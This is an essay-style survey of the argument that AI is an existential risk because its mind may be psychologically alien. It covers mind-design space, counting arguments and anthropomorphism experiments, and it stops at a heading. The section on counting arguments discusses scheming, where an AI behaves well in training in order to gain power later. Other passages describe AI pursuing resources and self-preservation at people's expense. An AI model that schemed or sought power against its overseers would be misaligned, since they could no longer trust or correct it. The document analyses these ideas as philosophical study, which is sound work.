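# The argument that AI is an existential risk because its mind may be psychologically alien

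## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a survey of the arguments for philosophers, uses the slightly wider term "catastrophic risk", which also covers globally devastating harm that humanity might recover from. It sets aside the danger that people will misuse AI and looks at risks intrinsic to certain kinds of system. The argument from alien minds concerns an intrinsic risk, which doesn't depend on anyone intending harm.

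The argument starts from the idea of a psychologically alien mind, one whose motives, concepts or ways of thinking differ so much from a human's that people can't predict it well using their ordinary understanding of minds. Octopuses may have such minds, but they can't threaten humanity. A general AI, which can do almost any intellectual task a person can, might be both alien and powerful.

The argument runs as follows. Possible minds differ from one another far more than human minds do. People predict other minds mostly by treating them as versions of their own, which works well enough on people but may fail badly on anything else. High intelligence does not bring humanlike aims with it, current methods of making AI do not reliably instil them, and nobody can yet inspect a system and determine its aims. Humanity may therefore build a powerful AI without knowing its aims, and a powerful agent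 with unknown aims is likely to cause a catastrophe.

### The steps

1. Possible minds vary enormously. Human minds take up a small part of the space of possible minds, which is the set of all minds that could exist.
2. People predict other minds mainly by analogy with their own, and the analogy works only for minds like theirs.
3. High intelligence does not bring humanlike aims, as Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name of the orthogonality thesis.
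4. Present ways of making AI do not reliably bring humanlike aims either.
5. Nobody can yet read a system's aims directly.
6. So the aims of a powerful AI may be unknown to the people who build it and to everyone else.
7. A powerful agent with unknown aims is likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

"Aims" here covers both final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with a further goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It doesn't value money for its own sake, but it has a reason to get some because money would pay for research assistants and computers. Steps 3 to 6 are about final goals. Step 7 relies on instrumental goals, because its defenders expect agents with very different final goals to share some instrumental ones, such as staying in operation and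 gaining resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

Steps 1 to 5 take away reasons for confidence about a machine's aims, but they don't show that those aims will be bad or even strange. Someone might expect an AI to have familiar aims because minds in general have them, because clever minds arrive at them, because its makers put them there, or because its makers have checked. If all four reasons fail, we don't know what the AI's aims will be, which is step 6. One good reason would therefore be enough to stop the argument. For example, a dependable way of reading a system's aims would defeat step 6 however odd the system was in other respects.

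Step 7 is a different kind of claim because it draws a forecast from ignorance. Not knowing what an agent wants, by itself, supports only the conclusion that many things might happen. Bostrom thinks we can still make some predictions about alien minds, and he lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) would do. Its designers might succeed in giving it a particular goal, which it will then pursue. It might start as a detailed copy of a human brain and inherit human motives. Or we might work out which instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal, and expect it to pursue those. The first way amounts to denying step 4, and the second avoids the problem by starting from a human mind. Defenders of step 7 rely on the third, which needs no knowledge of the system's final goals. The argument therefore requires that we can't predict an alien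 mind's final goals but can predict fairly well which instrumental goals it would pursue.

A stronger variant of the argument hardly relies on our ignorance. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present methods will produce strange aims, not just that they might. Defenders of this variant have more to prove at step 4 and less at step 7, because they already have a view about what the aims will be like.

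Neither version proves that AI is an existential risk. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat arguments of this kind as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible, rather than very probable, and they report little agreement on how likely a catastrophe is.

### How developers make a language model

Step 4 depends on how developers make AI systems. The systems that matter most at present are language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make them in two main stages.

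The first is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human-written material. After each prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuation a little more likely. With enough of this training, a model can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires it to learn a great deal about how people talk, argue and behave.

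The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers questions or attempts tasks and receives a score, called the reward, for how well it did. The scores may come from human raters, from another model that imitates those raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program runs correctly. The procedure then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Bales and colleagues point out that the designer never specifies how the system is to do the task. The designer doesn't write in a final goal either. If the finished model has one, it is a by-product of adjustments based only on the model's behaviour.

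Pretraining trains the model on human material. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to doubt that the model's motives will be wholly strange, since it must understand what people mean by "honesty" or "helpfulness" early in its development. Reinforcement learning gives the argument more support, because it rewards outward behaviour, and many different inner motives could produce the same good behaviour.

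### Three senses of "alien"

The word does several jobs in this literature, and the argument is easier to judge once they are apart.

A mind can be alien in its motives. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The AI could share our concepts of a grain and of counting, and could plan the job much as a competent surveyor would. It is alien because no human being wants to count sand above everything else. Bostrom thinks an AI's motives could be stranger than those of an extraterrestrial. The extraterrestrial would presumably have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators or its young, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

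A mind can also be alien in its concepts. The best example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Carlsmith notes that such programs are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so that the program mislabels them but a person would not. The program and the person agree on nearly every ordinary photograph of a cat, but the program must be sorting by something other than what the person sees, and the difference shows only in unusual cases.

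Finally, a mind can be alien in how it thinks. Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent system might have nothing that clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires. This would be the deepest kind of strangeness. We could at least ask what the sand-counter wants, but folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, would not apply to a system like this.

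An AI can have one of these without the others, and they bear on different steps. Step 3 is about motives only. Step 5 becomes much harder if the concepts or the way of thinking are alien too, since an observer who found the system's goal would still have to translate it. Carlsmith would judge alienness by how far the behaviour of the system as a whole departs from what a humanlike system would do. He warns that it isn't enough to find that an AI's behaviour comes out of a messy tangle of rules of thumb, since the same is true of people, or that its machinery works differently from ours. His test seems right for this argument, which is about prediction. A mind with very foreign machinery that behaved like a decent person would not be alien in the relevant sense, at least for as long as the resemblance lasted.

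### Alien, hostile, conscious, misaligned

An alien AI could harm people without being hostile to them. Bostrom's sand-counting AI, for example, might harm them because they were in the way or because it wanted resources they depend on. Hatred and revenge are recognisably human motives, so an AI that rebelled out of resentment would in one respect be less alien than Bostrom's.

The argument also doesn't need the AI to be conscious. Bales and colleagues write about power-seeking AI in general that a system could be good at the tasks that are useful for gaining power, which is what matters, without having consciousness, personhood or humanlike beliefs and desires. A reader who is sure that no computer will ever feel anything can still accept all seven steps, as long as "mind" and "wants" refer to what a system does and tends to bring about.

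Alienness is harder to distinguish from misalignment. A misaligned AI is one whose behaviour goes against what its designers intended. An AI could be misaligned in a familiar way, such as being greedy for power as some people are. An AI could also be alien and do no harm. Image classifiers, for example, make odd mistakes but are reliable enough for real use. Carlsmith treats the fear of alien AI as one version of a broader fear, that an AI's motives must be "exactly right" to be safe and will not be. If that broader fear is justified, an AI's motives could fall short because its mind is alien, or because its mind is humanlike with small flaws. Much of the case for catastrophe might therefore survive without the claim that AI is alien.

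### Who makes the argument, and where

The early statements come from a small group of people. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who works outside the universities with the support of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was already comparing AI and human psychology in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. His best-known early treatment is *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky 2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. One of its themes is that people think they understand AI much better than they do, which is similar to step 2. His 2025 book with his colleague Soares is for a general audience.

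Nick Bostrom is the academic philosopher among the main proponents. He was in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when he published the 2012 article in *Minds and Machines*, and he developed the same ideas at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Joe Carlsmith trained as a philosopher but has worked outside universities, and he published his 2024 and 2025 essays on the subject mostly online. He was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the one on humanlike motives. Carlsmith accepts the argument only in part. He finds it quite plausible that AIs built by current methods have strange motives, and he thinks relying on such AIs would be extremely dangerous once they are smarter than people, but he doubts that disaster follows as directly as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

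Much of the argument appears in books for general readers and in online essays, without academic peer review. The lack of review doesn't make the argument wrong, but it lets the premises vary from one text to the next. The seven steps above are therefore a composite that no single author states in this form.

### How often people make it

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) gives some evidence of how the argument circulates in public talk. It uses 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long interview show with many guests from AI research and industry, covering 408 speakers up to April 2025. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately extracted each speaker's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their results and chose one or merged them. In the first version of the study,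 from December 2025, this produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, which the models sorted into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral.

For a revision in September 2026 the researchers grouped similar chains of reasoning under common names. One of the names is "Alien AI minds evade human understanding". The chain starts from the claim that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious, embodied or similar to a human mind. Its thinking or goals may then lie outside human imagination, people fail to recognise or predict it, and this blindness lets it dominate or harm them. That is a compressed version of steps 1, 2, 6 and 7. The researchers list it apart from its neighbours:

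| Chain of reasoning | Side | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable | Pessimistic | 6 | 4 |
| Alien AI minds evade human understanding | Pessimistic | 5 | 4 |
| Hostile AI uprising destroys humanity | Pessimistic | 4 | 4 |
| AI without evolved drives lacks threat motivation | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
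| Genuine intelligence precludes single-minded catastrophic goals | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |

Five chains from four people is a small number, even on the pessimistic side of this part of the debate, on whether anyone can engineer an AI's motives and keep it under control, which has 35 chains in all. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the guests of one podcast are not a representative sample, and about 88% of them are men. The software may also have made people's arguments tidier than they were, since in the first version nearly 96% of the chains contained at least one premise that the models had to supply. The counts still support the view that the alien-mind argument comes up in conversation as a recognisable argument, separate from the fear of a machine uprising and much rarer than the plain worry about misaligned goals.

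Five optimistic speakers accept that AI will be unlike us, and that is why they aren't worried. They argue that the human urge to dominate comes from natural selection, that AI has no such history, and that it therefore has no motive to threaten anyone.

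## The range of possible minds

Those optimists, like the pessimists, accept step 1, that possible minds vary enormously. The idea is older than the debate about AI risk and began as a proposal about how to study minds. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman (1984) argued that researchers should compare the many mental skills that different systems have, and the software-like designs behind those skills, instead of looking for one line between things with minds and things without. The science writer Ball (2022) adds that Sloman thought it was time to bring in what people had learned from animals and computers. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in the space the animals on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build.

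Sloman asked which designs for minds are possible and how they relate to one another, while later writers on AI risk have mostly cared about how large the space of possible minds is. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) took up Sloman's task by treating every mind as a piece of software, and he offers a proof that there are infinitely many. This follows easily if minds are software, since a programmer can always add one more stored fact to a program, but the resulting minds could all be rather alike.

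### Yudkowsky's map and Bostrom's neighbours

AI risk theorists take their picture of possible minds from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter on global risk. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) asks readers to imagine a map of all possible mind designs. A tiny circle in one corner holds every human being. A larger circle around it, still tiny, holds all biological life, and the rest of the map is minds in general. The map sits within a larger space of what he calls optimization processes, which includes things that produce complicated working machinery without having a mind, such as natural selection.

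Yudkowsky remarks that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. People and petunias share ancestors, and evolution preserves some very old parts. The genes that lay out an embryo's body, for example, are often the same in humans and fruit flies, because so many other genes depend on them that almost any change would be ruinous. Two AI designs need not share any ancestor. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, though, because things made from the same parts can still be very different, as a prison and a nursery built from the same bricks are.

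Bostrom makes a similar point by comparing the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. He thinks their personalities seem vastly different to us because we judge them against the other humans we know. On a scale that covered all possible minds, they would be close together. Someone who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose, and under a microscope would find the same layers of cortex, types of neuron and neurotransmitters.

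He concedes in a footnote that differences which look small can matter a great deal to how something works. This concession is more important than its place in a footnote suggests. Arendt and Hill are close in anatomy, but in what they found worth doing with a life, Arendt might be further from Hill than a computer program that writes his sort of joke is. Calling two minds "near" or "far" apart therefore means nothing until someone says which features count.

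### Why humans form a tight cluster

Yudkowsky argues that we should expect human brains to be alike, and he credits the argument to 1992 work by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. It concerns complex adaptations, which are biological traits, such as wings, that need many genes working together.

Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them, independently of the others. An organism gets the working adaptation only if it has all ten. The chance of that is 1/2 multiplied by itself ten times, so on average only one organism in 1,024 has the complete adaptation, even though each gene is common. Yudkowsky's essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* gives a more extreme case, in which six genes each occur in a tenth of the population and the chance of having all six is one in a million. Natural selection barely favors genes that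 are so rarely useful, so a complex adaptation can't spread while its genes are distributed this way.

A complex adaptation has to build up one gene at a time, and Yudkowsky works through the figures in another essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. Gene A is useful by itself, while gene B gives a 5% advantage only to organisms that also have A. As a rule of thumb, the chance that a new copy of a gene will spread to everyone is twice its average advantage. While only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 1% of 5%, or 0.05%, so its chance of spreading is about 0.1%. Once the whole population has A, B's average advantage is the full 5%, and its chance rises to roughly 10%. B therefore tends to spread only after A has. Later genes come to depend on both, and by the time the adaptation is elaborate, nearly every member of the species has it, just as robins all have wings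 even though some have smoother feathers than others.

If brains evolved in the same way, people everywhere should have the same basic mental equipment. Evolutionary psychologists call this the psychic unity of humankind. Yudkowsky cites as evidence emotions such as joy, fear and disgust, which he says people in every known culture feel and show with the same facial expressions.

Yudkowsky allows one exception. Males and females can differ in complex ways, because neither sex ever drives the other out. Several readers of his essay proposed others. Some gene variants help their carriers while they are rare and lose the advantage when they are common, so they neither take over nor die out, and one reader suggested that human personality types persist in this way. Another pointed out that B can spread when only 20% of the population has A, as long as B does no harm without it. In the example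 above, B would then have an average advantage of 1%, which is small but not negligible. These objections seem right, and they mean that his phrase "necessarily universal" is too strong. They do little to weaken the claim that nobody is born with an elaborate mental faculty that most other people lack.

However, the argument is about mental machinery, and people with the same machinery can become monks or gangsters. Gyges observes in *Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay against the case for inevitable doom, that even among humans, people want many things, often vastly different from one another. Humans are therefore a good deal more alike in their mental machinery than in their final goals.

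The biology is still useful to the argument because it explains why our experience of minds is so narrow. Every mind we know from the inside, and nearly every one we deal with as an equal, belongs to a single sexually reproducing species. Engineers don't face the constraint that keeps that species uniform, because they can change fifty parts of a design at once without waiting for each change to spread through a population. We can't predict from the biological argument where in the space of possible minds their designs will fall.

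### What the map rules out

Yudkowsky uses the map mainly to discourage generalisations about AI. The claim that every possible AI would respect human life is false if there is a single counterexample, whereas the claim that some possible AI would respect human life needs only a single example. The more possible minds there are, the more room there is for both a counterexample to the first claim and an example of the second.

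Yudkowsky put a figure on the range of possible minds in a 2008 essay, which Gyges quotes. He considers only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so there are 2^1,000,000,000,000 descriptions a trillion bits long, a number with about 300 billion digits. He says a claim about all these minds has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, makes the same argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, which give 2^1,000,000,000 minds.

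The difference between a trillion and a billion bits doesn't matter, and the numbers support the argument less than they appear to. Most strings of a trillion bits would describe nothing that works, let alone a mind. More importantly, the "chances" for a generalization to fail are not independent. Any mind that reliably beats grandmasters at chess can tell a legal move from an illegal one. There is no counterexample among any number of possible minds, because the ability requires the property. General claims about minds can be safe when they follow from what a mind is able to do.

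Defenders of the alien-mind argument also rely on generalisations about possible minds, such as instrumental convergence, which step 7 depends on. Gyges complains that defenders of instrumental convergence accept this much structure in the space of minds but don't look for structure that could help people avoid bad outcomes. Their position is consistent, since Bostrom attributes the shared instrumental goals to "many intelligent agents", not to every possible one. Arbital's position is also compatible with asking what most mind designs are like. But if someone objects to an optimist's claims because minds are too varied to generalise about, the same objection applies to step 7.

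With such a wide range of possible minds, it is as hard to show that all AIs would be dangerous as to show that all would be safe. Some possible minds are presumably much kinder than ours. According to Arbital, the answer to most questions about what AI will do depends on the AI's exact design.

### From a large space to a likely distance

Step 1 is about which minds could exist. Concluding that an actual AI will probably be far from us also requires a probability measure, which assigns each region of the space a share of the total probability. The area of a region on Yudkowsky's map doesn't show how likely it is, just as the fact that ocean covers most of the Earth's surface doesn't make it likely that a given person lives there.

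If we estimate the chance of a humanlike AI by weighting options equally, the answer depends on what we count as an option. Suppose there are eight possible designs, one of which is humanlike. If we give every design the same weight, the chance of a humanlike AI is 1/8. Now suppose that engineers have two methods for making AI. Method A always produces the humanlike design, and Method B produces one of the other seven, each with equal probability. If we give the two methods the same weight, the chance of a humanlike AI is 1/2, and each of the other designs has a chance of 1/14.

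The chance of a humanlike AI is the chance that engineers use a given method multiplied by the chance that the method yields a humanlike design, summed over all methods. In the toy case, this is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 0) = 1/2. The table adds one version in which engineers use method A nine times out of ten, and another in which method B can produce 70 strange designs instead of seven.

| How we weight the options | Chance of a humanlike AI, 7 strange designs | Chance of a humanlike AI, 70 strange designs |
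|---|---|---|
| Every design equally | 1/8 | 1/71 |
| Both methods equally | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Method A nine times out of ten | 9/10 | 9/10 |

Adding strange designs to the space of possible minds lowers the chance of a humanlike mind only for someone who considers every design equally likely. For anyone else, the added designs share the probability already assigned to method B.

If Yampolskiy is right that there are infinitely many minds, we can't weight them all equally. Probabilities must add up to one, but if infinitely many programs each had the same probability, the total would be zero if that probability were zero and infinite if it were any higher. Some programs must therefore be more likely than others, and we can't tell which from the size of the space.

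Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle in geometry, raises the same problem without made-up methods. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, applies it to the goals of AI systems. In the puzzle, an equal-sided triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and someone draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. The problem is to find how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

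- Pick two points on the circle at random and join them. Put one corner of the triangle at the first point. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, pick a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the half of the radius nearer the centre, so the answer is 1/2.
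- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within a smaller circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method of drawing a random chord of a circle spreads probability evenly over something different, and none has a better claim to the word "random". Questions about the probable length of a random chord therefore have no answer until we know how the chord is drawn. The essay concludes that an argument about AI from the share of possible goals that are friendly has the same gap. A goal is one simplified description of a very complicated system, much as a midpoint is one description of a chord, and proportions that hold for goals may not hold for the systems that have them. A Mercator map distorts proportions in a similar way, showing Greenland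 as nearly as big as Africa, which is actually about 14 times larger.

Yudkowsky knew that engineers can find rare designs in a large space of possibilities. In the 2006 draft he notes the theorem that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program carries out multiplication. Engineers still make chips that multiply reliably, because they deliberately use designs they understand. He worries that AI researchers may instead pile up algorithms that happen to work, without deeply understanding how the whole system operates, and still believe that the result will be friendly. This argument is about methods, so it would be just as strong if the space of minds were small.

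### The dispute over counting arguments

A counting argument moves from "there are many more Xs than Ys" to "we will probably get an X." Gyges compares the AI version to a creationist one. Some creationists count the possible proteins, find that only a tiny fraction of them work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. But evolution modifies parts that already work rather than searching at random. The proteins in our eyes that respond to red and to green light, for example, are about 96% similar. AI developers also start from what they have, which is earlier AI systems and data that people produced. The nearest practical equivalent to drawing a mind at random is an untrained neural network, and Gyges points out that it outputs either nothing or noise.

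Gyges thinks that counting has always been the core of Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position. Some of the quotations in the essay support this, including a claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however its makers trained it. But the 2006 draft doesn't fit this description, because it attributes the danger to builders who don't understand what they are building.

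The comparison with creationism also has a weak point, which is that an AI with bad aims might still score well in training. Natural selection produces working proteins because organisms with broken ones tend to die, but training would produce good aims in the same way only if bad aims reliably lowered the score. Gyges doesn't claim that AI is inherently safe, and grants that something nonhuman could easily be as different from us as a crab is.

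The most closely argued part of the dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power and pursue its own aims later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses two counting arguments for expecting it. The strict version is that an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-range goal and earn high reward by pretending. There are therefore more kinds of schemer, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers what he calls the hazy version. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantive weight unless there is some reason to think training would avoid them. He admits that this is "not especially principled", but it is more careful than the strict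 version because it doesn't require the ways to be equally likely and concludes only that we shouldn't dismiss scheming.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody about overfitting, which is when a network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. They use an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 problems to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. The number of assignments that get all 992 training problems right has about 430 million digits, and the share of those that also get even half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary high-precision software to compute. The strict argument's logic implies that the network was practically certain to overfit, but it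 learned to add.

Belrose and Pope cite evidence that bad solutions were available to the network, though ordinary training didn't end up at them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues looked for such solutions by rewarding networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than guesswork on new data, and many had internal numbers similar to those of the good networks. In one experiment, ordinary training passed through a region full of networks that scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%, and ended at one that scored 98.5%. The result also bears on Bostrom's point about brains, since two networks with similar internal numbers can behave completely differently.

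Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. They say it works for dice because people design dice to make each face equally likely. Elsewhere, we can get whatever answer we like by changing how we divide up the outcomes. If the only options are that something happens or that it doesn't, everything has a probability of 50%. They think the hazy argument fails too, because one could argue in the same way that there are lots of ways to overfit. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

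That figure is hard to justify from the parody. If counting schemers can't tell us how likely scheming is, rejecting the count only returns us to what we believed before it, and doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Belrose and Pope have other reasons, about what kinds of solution neural networks tend to find, but they give them only briefly.

Most replies try to repair the count. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on the essay that more networks implement a simple rule than a complicated one, because a simple rule fixes few of a network's internal numbers and the rest can take almost any value. The rule for addition is simple, while a table that is right on 992 problems and arbitrary on all the others is extremely complicated. So if we count networks instead of tables, we should expect the network to learn to add. That is what actually happened, so the parody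 fails against the repaired count.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, applied this to goals. There is one goal of being helpful and a very long list of other goals, so a design that accepts whatever goal happens to be there takes less specifying than one that requires helpfulness. He also thinks scheming differs from addition. Testing a network on enough problems exposes a wrong rule for addition, but a schemer that understands its situation gives the right answers whatever its goal is, so more testing of the same kind doesn't expose it. Byrnes accepts that this requires an AI capable of effective deception and long-term planning, and that the count of possible goals is negligible evidence if such scheming is impossible for other reasons.

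A critic in the same discussion asked what counting the options adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is near 0.6. The critic also mentioned a video game experiment in which a program trained to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds was enough to fix this. A huge number of bizarre rules would also have fitted those rounds, but the program learned the intended one. This seems a fair point against the claim that training never gives people what they train for, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, because the program couldn't scheme.

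### What survives

The discussion under the 2026 essay came close to agreement. One commenter held that friendly minds would have a tiny share of the probability under almost any reasonable measure, unless someone had deliberately built friendliness into the measure. The essayist replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, but legs are common among clever animals because natural selection favours them. Nobody knows how hard it would be to set up a process that favours not killing people as reliably as natural selection favours legs.

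The commenter accepted that the outcome depends almost entirely on the details of training. To illustrate, he made up figures in which a neural network picked at random has practically no chance of being friendly, pretraining raises the chance to about 20%, and later training raises it to perhaps 50%. The starting figure hardly matters in a calculation like this, since any mistake about the effect of training would matter far more. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the writer allowed that counting gives some evidence, but he thought it should count for less the further it is from how people really train AI systems.

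I think this is about as much as the count can bear.

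## Why we cannot predict an alien mind by imagining ourselves in its place

Step 2 of the argument is that people aren't good at predicting unfamiliar minds, because they predict other minds mainly by using their own as a model. If people were good at it, the range of possible minds would matter less.

### How we predict other people

To predict how a colleague will react to losing a promotion, you imagine losing it yourself. You notice that you would feel hurt and want to complain to someone, and you expect the same of her, perhaps with a small correction because she is calmer than you are. You can't work out her reaction from the firing of her neurons, but you can predict it this way without a theory of disappointment, because your own brain already produces disappointment.

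Yudkowsky explains the method as a product of evolution. Our ancestors had to compete and cooperate with one another, and every powerful intelligence they met was human. Human brains work so similarly that a brain that used itself as a model of others would usually have been right. The method sometimes fails even between people. Yudkowsky and Soares remark in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, that people have died because they assumed someone else would do what they themselves would do.

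When we predict what a mind will do by imagining ourselves in its place, we get no warning if the mind is too different from ours for the method to work. If you ask someone what a superintelligent computer would do when its owners came to switch it off, they think of an answer at once, and it feels much like an answer about a human colleague. To produce an answer, they need only a situation and the belief that something intelligent is in it. In Yudkowsky's words, anthropomorphism "will go on generating predictions regardless". He suspects this is partly why AI researchers found it oddly easy to form false beliefs about what their designs would accomplish.

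Scientific training doesn't stop people from reasoning this way. Yudkowsky says that early biologists tried to predict the effects of natural selection by asking what they would do in its place. This produced a good deal of nonsense, which other biologists only began to clear away systematically in the late 1960s.

Self-simulation may be only part of how people understand other minds. Barlev (2019) discusses the suggestion that people form their ideas of extraordinary beings, such as the Christian God, by adapting their concept of a person. On this view, they rely largely on stored expectations about persons and don't have to imagine being God. The difference hardly affects step 2, because both methods start from a human being. *Social Cognition Unbound*, a psychology article, attributes much of the variation in how strongly people anthropomorphise to three factors: what they know about agents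 and happen to call to mind, how much they want social contact, and how much they want to understand and control their surroundings.

### The experiments on God and Uncomp

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from an experiment about religion. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) tested whether people's everyday idea of God matches the beliefs they profess. They gave university students, some of them atheists, a questionnaire about God and asked them to answer as if God exists. About 94% agreed that God can do several mental activities at once, and none said God is in only one place at a time.

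The students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy catches his leg between two rocks in a river and prays for help. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but before long God pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets free. After each story, the students had about two seconds per item to say whether the story had included a given piece of information. Most items concerned plain facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. Others concerned God, such as whether God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. The story doesn't say so, and a God who can do many things at once wouldn't need to finish one first. The correct answer to every item about God was "no".

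The students got 86.2% of the plain facts right but only 38.8% of the items about God. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so confusion alone doesn't explain their errors. In filling in the story, they had imagined a God who attends to one thing at a time, moves about and can't hear birds over a jet.

Another 15 students heard the same stories, slightly adapted, with God replaced by a computer of the year 4093 named Uncomp. Barrett and Keil described it as a network of microscopic disks covering every square centimetre of the Earth. The disks never move, the network has no central processor, and Uncomp can read minds and do many things in many places at once. Fourteen of the students then got full marks on a quiz about this description, and the other missed one question. They still got 49.1% of the items about Uncomp right, against 81.5% of the plain facts, and some of them remembered stories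 in which Uncomp moved.

Yudkowsky concludes that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as human, though not quite as much as they do God. This fairly summarizes Barrett and Keil's interpretation, but the Uncomp score is weaker evidence than the God score. It is almost exactly what guessing would produce, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the students pictured Uncomp as humanlike or had no clear picture of it. Barrett and Keil suggest that the idea may have been too new and complicated for the students to apply.

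Further experiments, which Yudkowsky doesn't mention, are more informative. Barrett and Keil gave new groups the stories in print and let them read for as long as they liked. The table shows accuracy on the items about the main character divided by accuracy on the plain facts, so 100% would mean equal accuracy on both. Westh calculated the figure for the group that heard the stories after answering questions about God.

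| Main character | How people met the stories | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| God | On tape | 45.1% |
| God, after questions about God's nature | On tape | 54.9% |
| Uncomp | On tape | 59.9% |
| Superman | In print | 46.1% |
| God, with an instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | In print | 55.9% |
| God | In print | 62.2% |
| God, after a survey listing relevant properties | In print | 76.6% |
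| Three invented beings, with descriptions to hand | In print | 92.5% |

Telling readers to think of God as radically different from a human did not measurably help, but they made very few mistakes about three invented beings called Mog, Beebo and Swek when they could look up what each one was like. Specific facts about a mind seem to help people much more than a general warning that it is strange. This makes the bias look easier to correct than Yudkowsky's summary suggests. The difficulty remains for AI, though, because the readers had an accurate description of Mog and nobody can yet provide one of a future AI's aims.

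Peter Westh, a scholar of religion, doubts that the experiments reveal a default way of thinking. In *Anthropomorphism in God concepts* (2011), he argues that the stories prompt readers to imagine a humanlike God. The story of the drowning boy reads "Though God was answering another prayer", and the word "though" implies that answering one prayer should have interfered with answering the other. Readers can pick up this hint just by understanding the English. Westh proposes repeating the experiment without such cues, and expects the effect to shrink but not vanish.

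Barrett and Keil reply that readers of the Mog stories met similar wording and mostly resisted it. But those readers also had a written description that countered its effect, so the result fits Westh's account too. His objection matters less to Yudkowsky's argument than to a theory of religion, because people usually think about future AI through stories. If stories make any powerful agent seem human, the resulting predictions will be wrong whatever the cause.

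A bigger gap is that step 2 concerns aims, whereas the experiments were about location, the senses and attention, and never tested whether people credit a strange agent with human motives. Uncomp would have suited that test poorly, because its description says that it has programs for ethics and emotions and that the United Nations built it to do good. The samples were also small and American. Heiphetz (2015) notes that experiments on religious thinking have mostly used Western participants and Judeo-Christian ideas of God, although Westh reports a similar result from Barrett's later study of Hindu participants.

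### The bug-eyed monster

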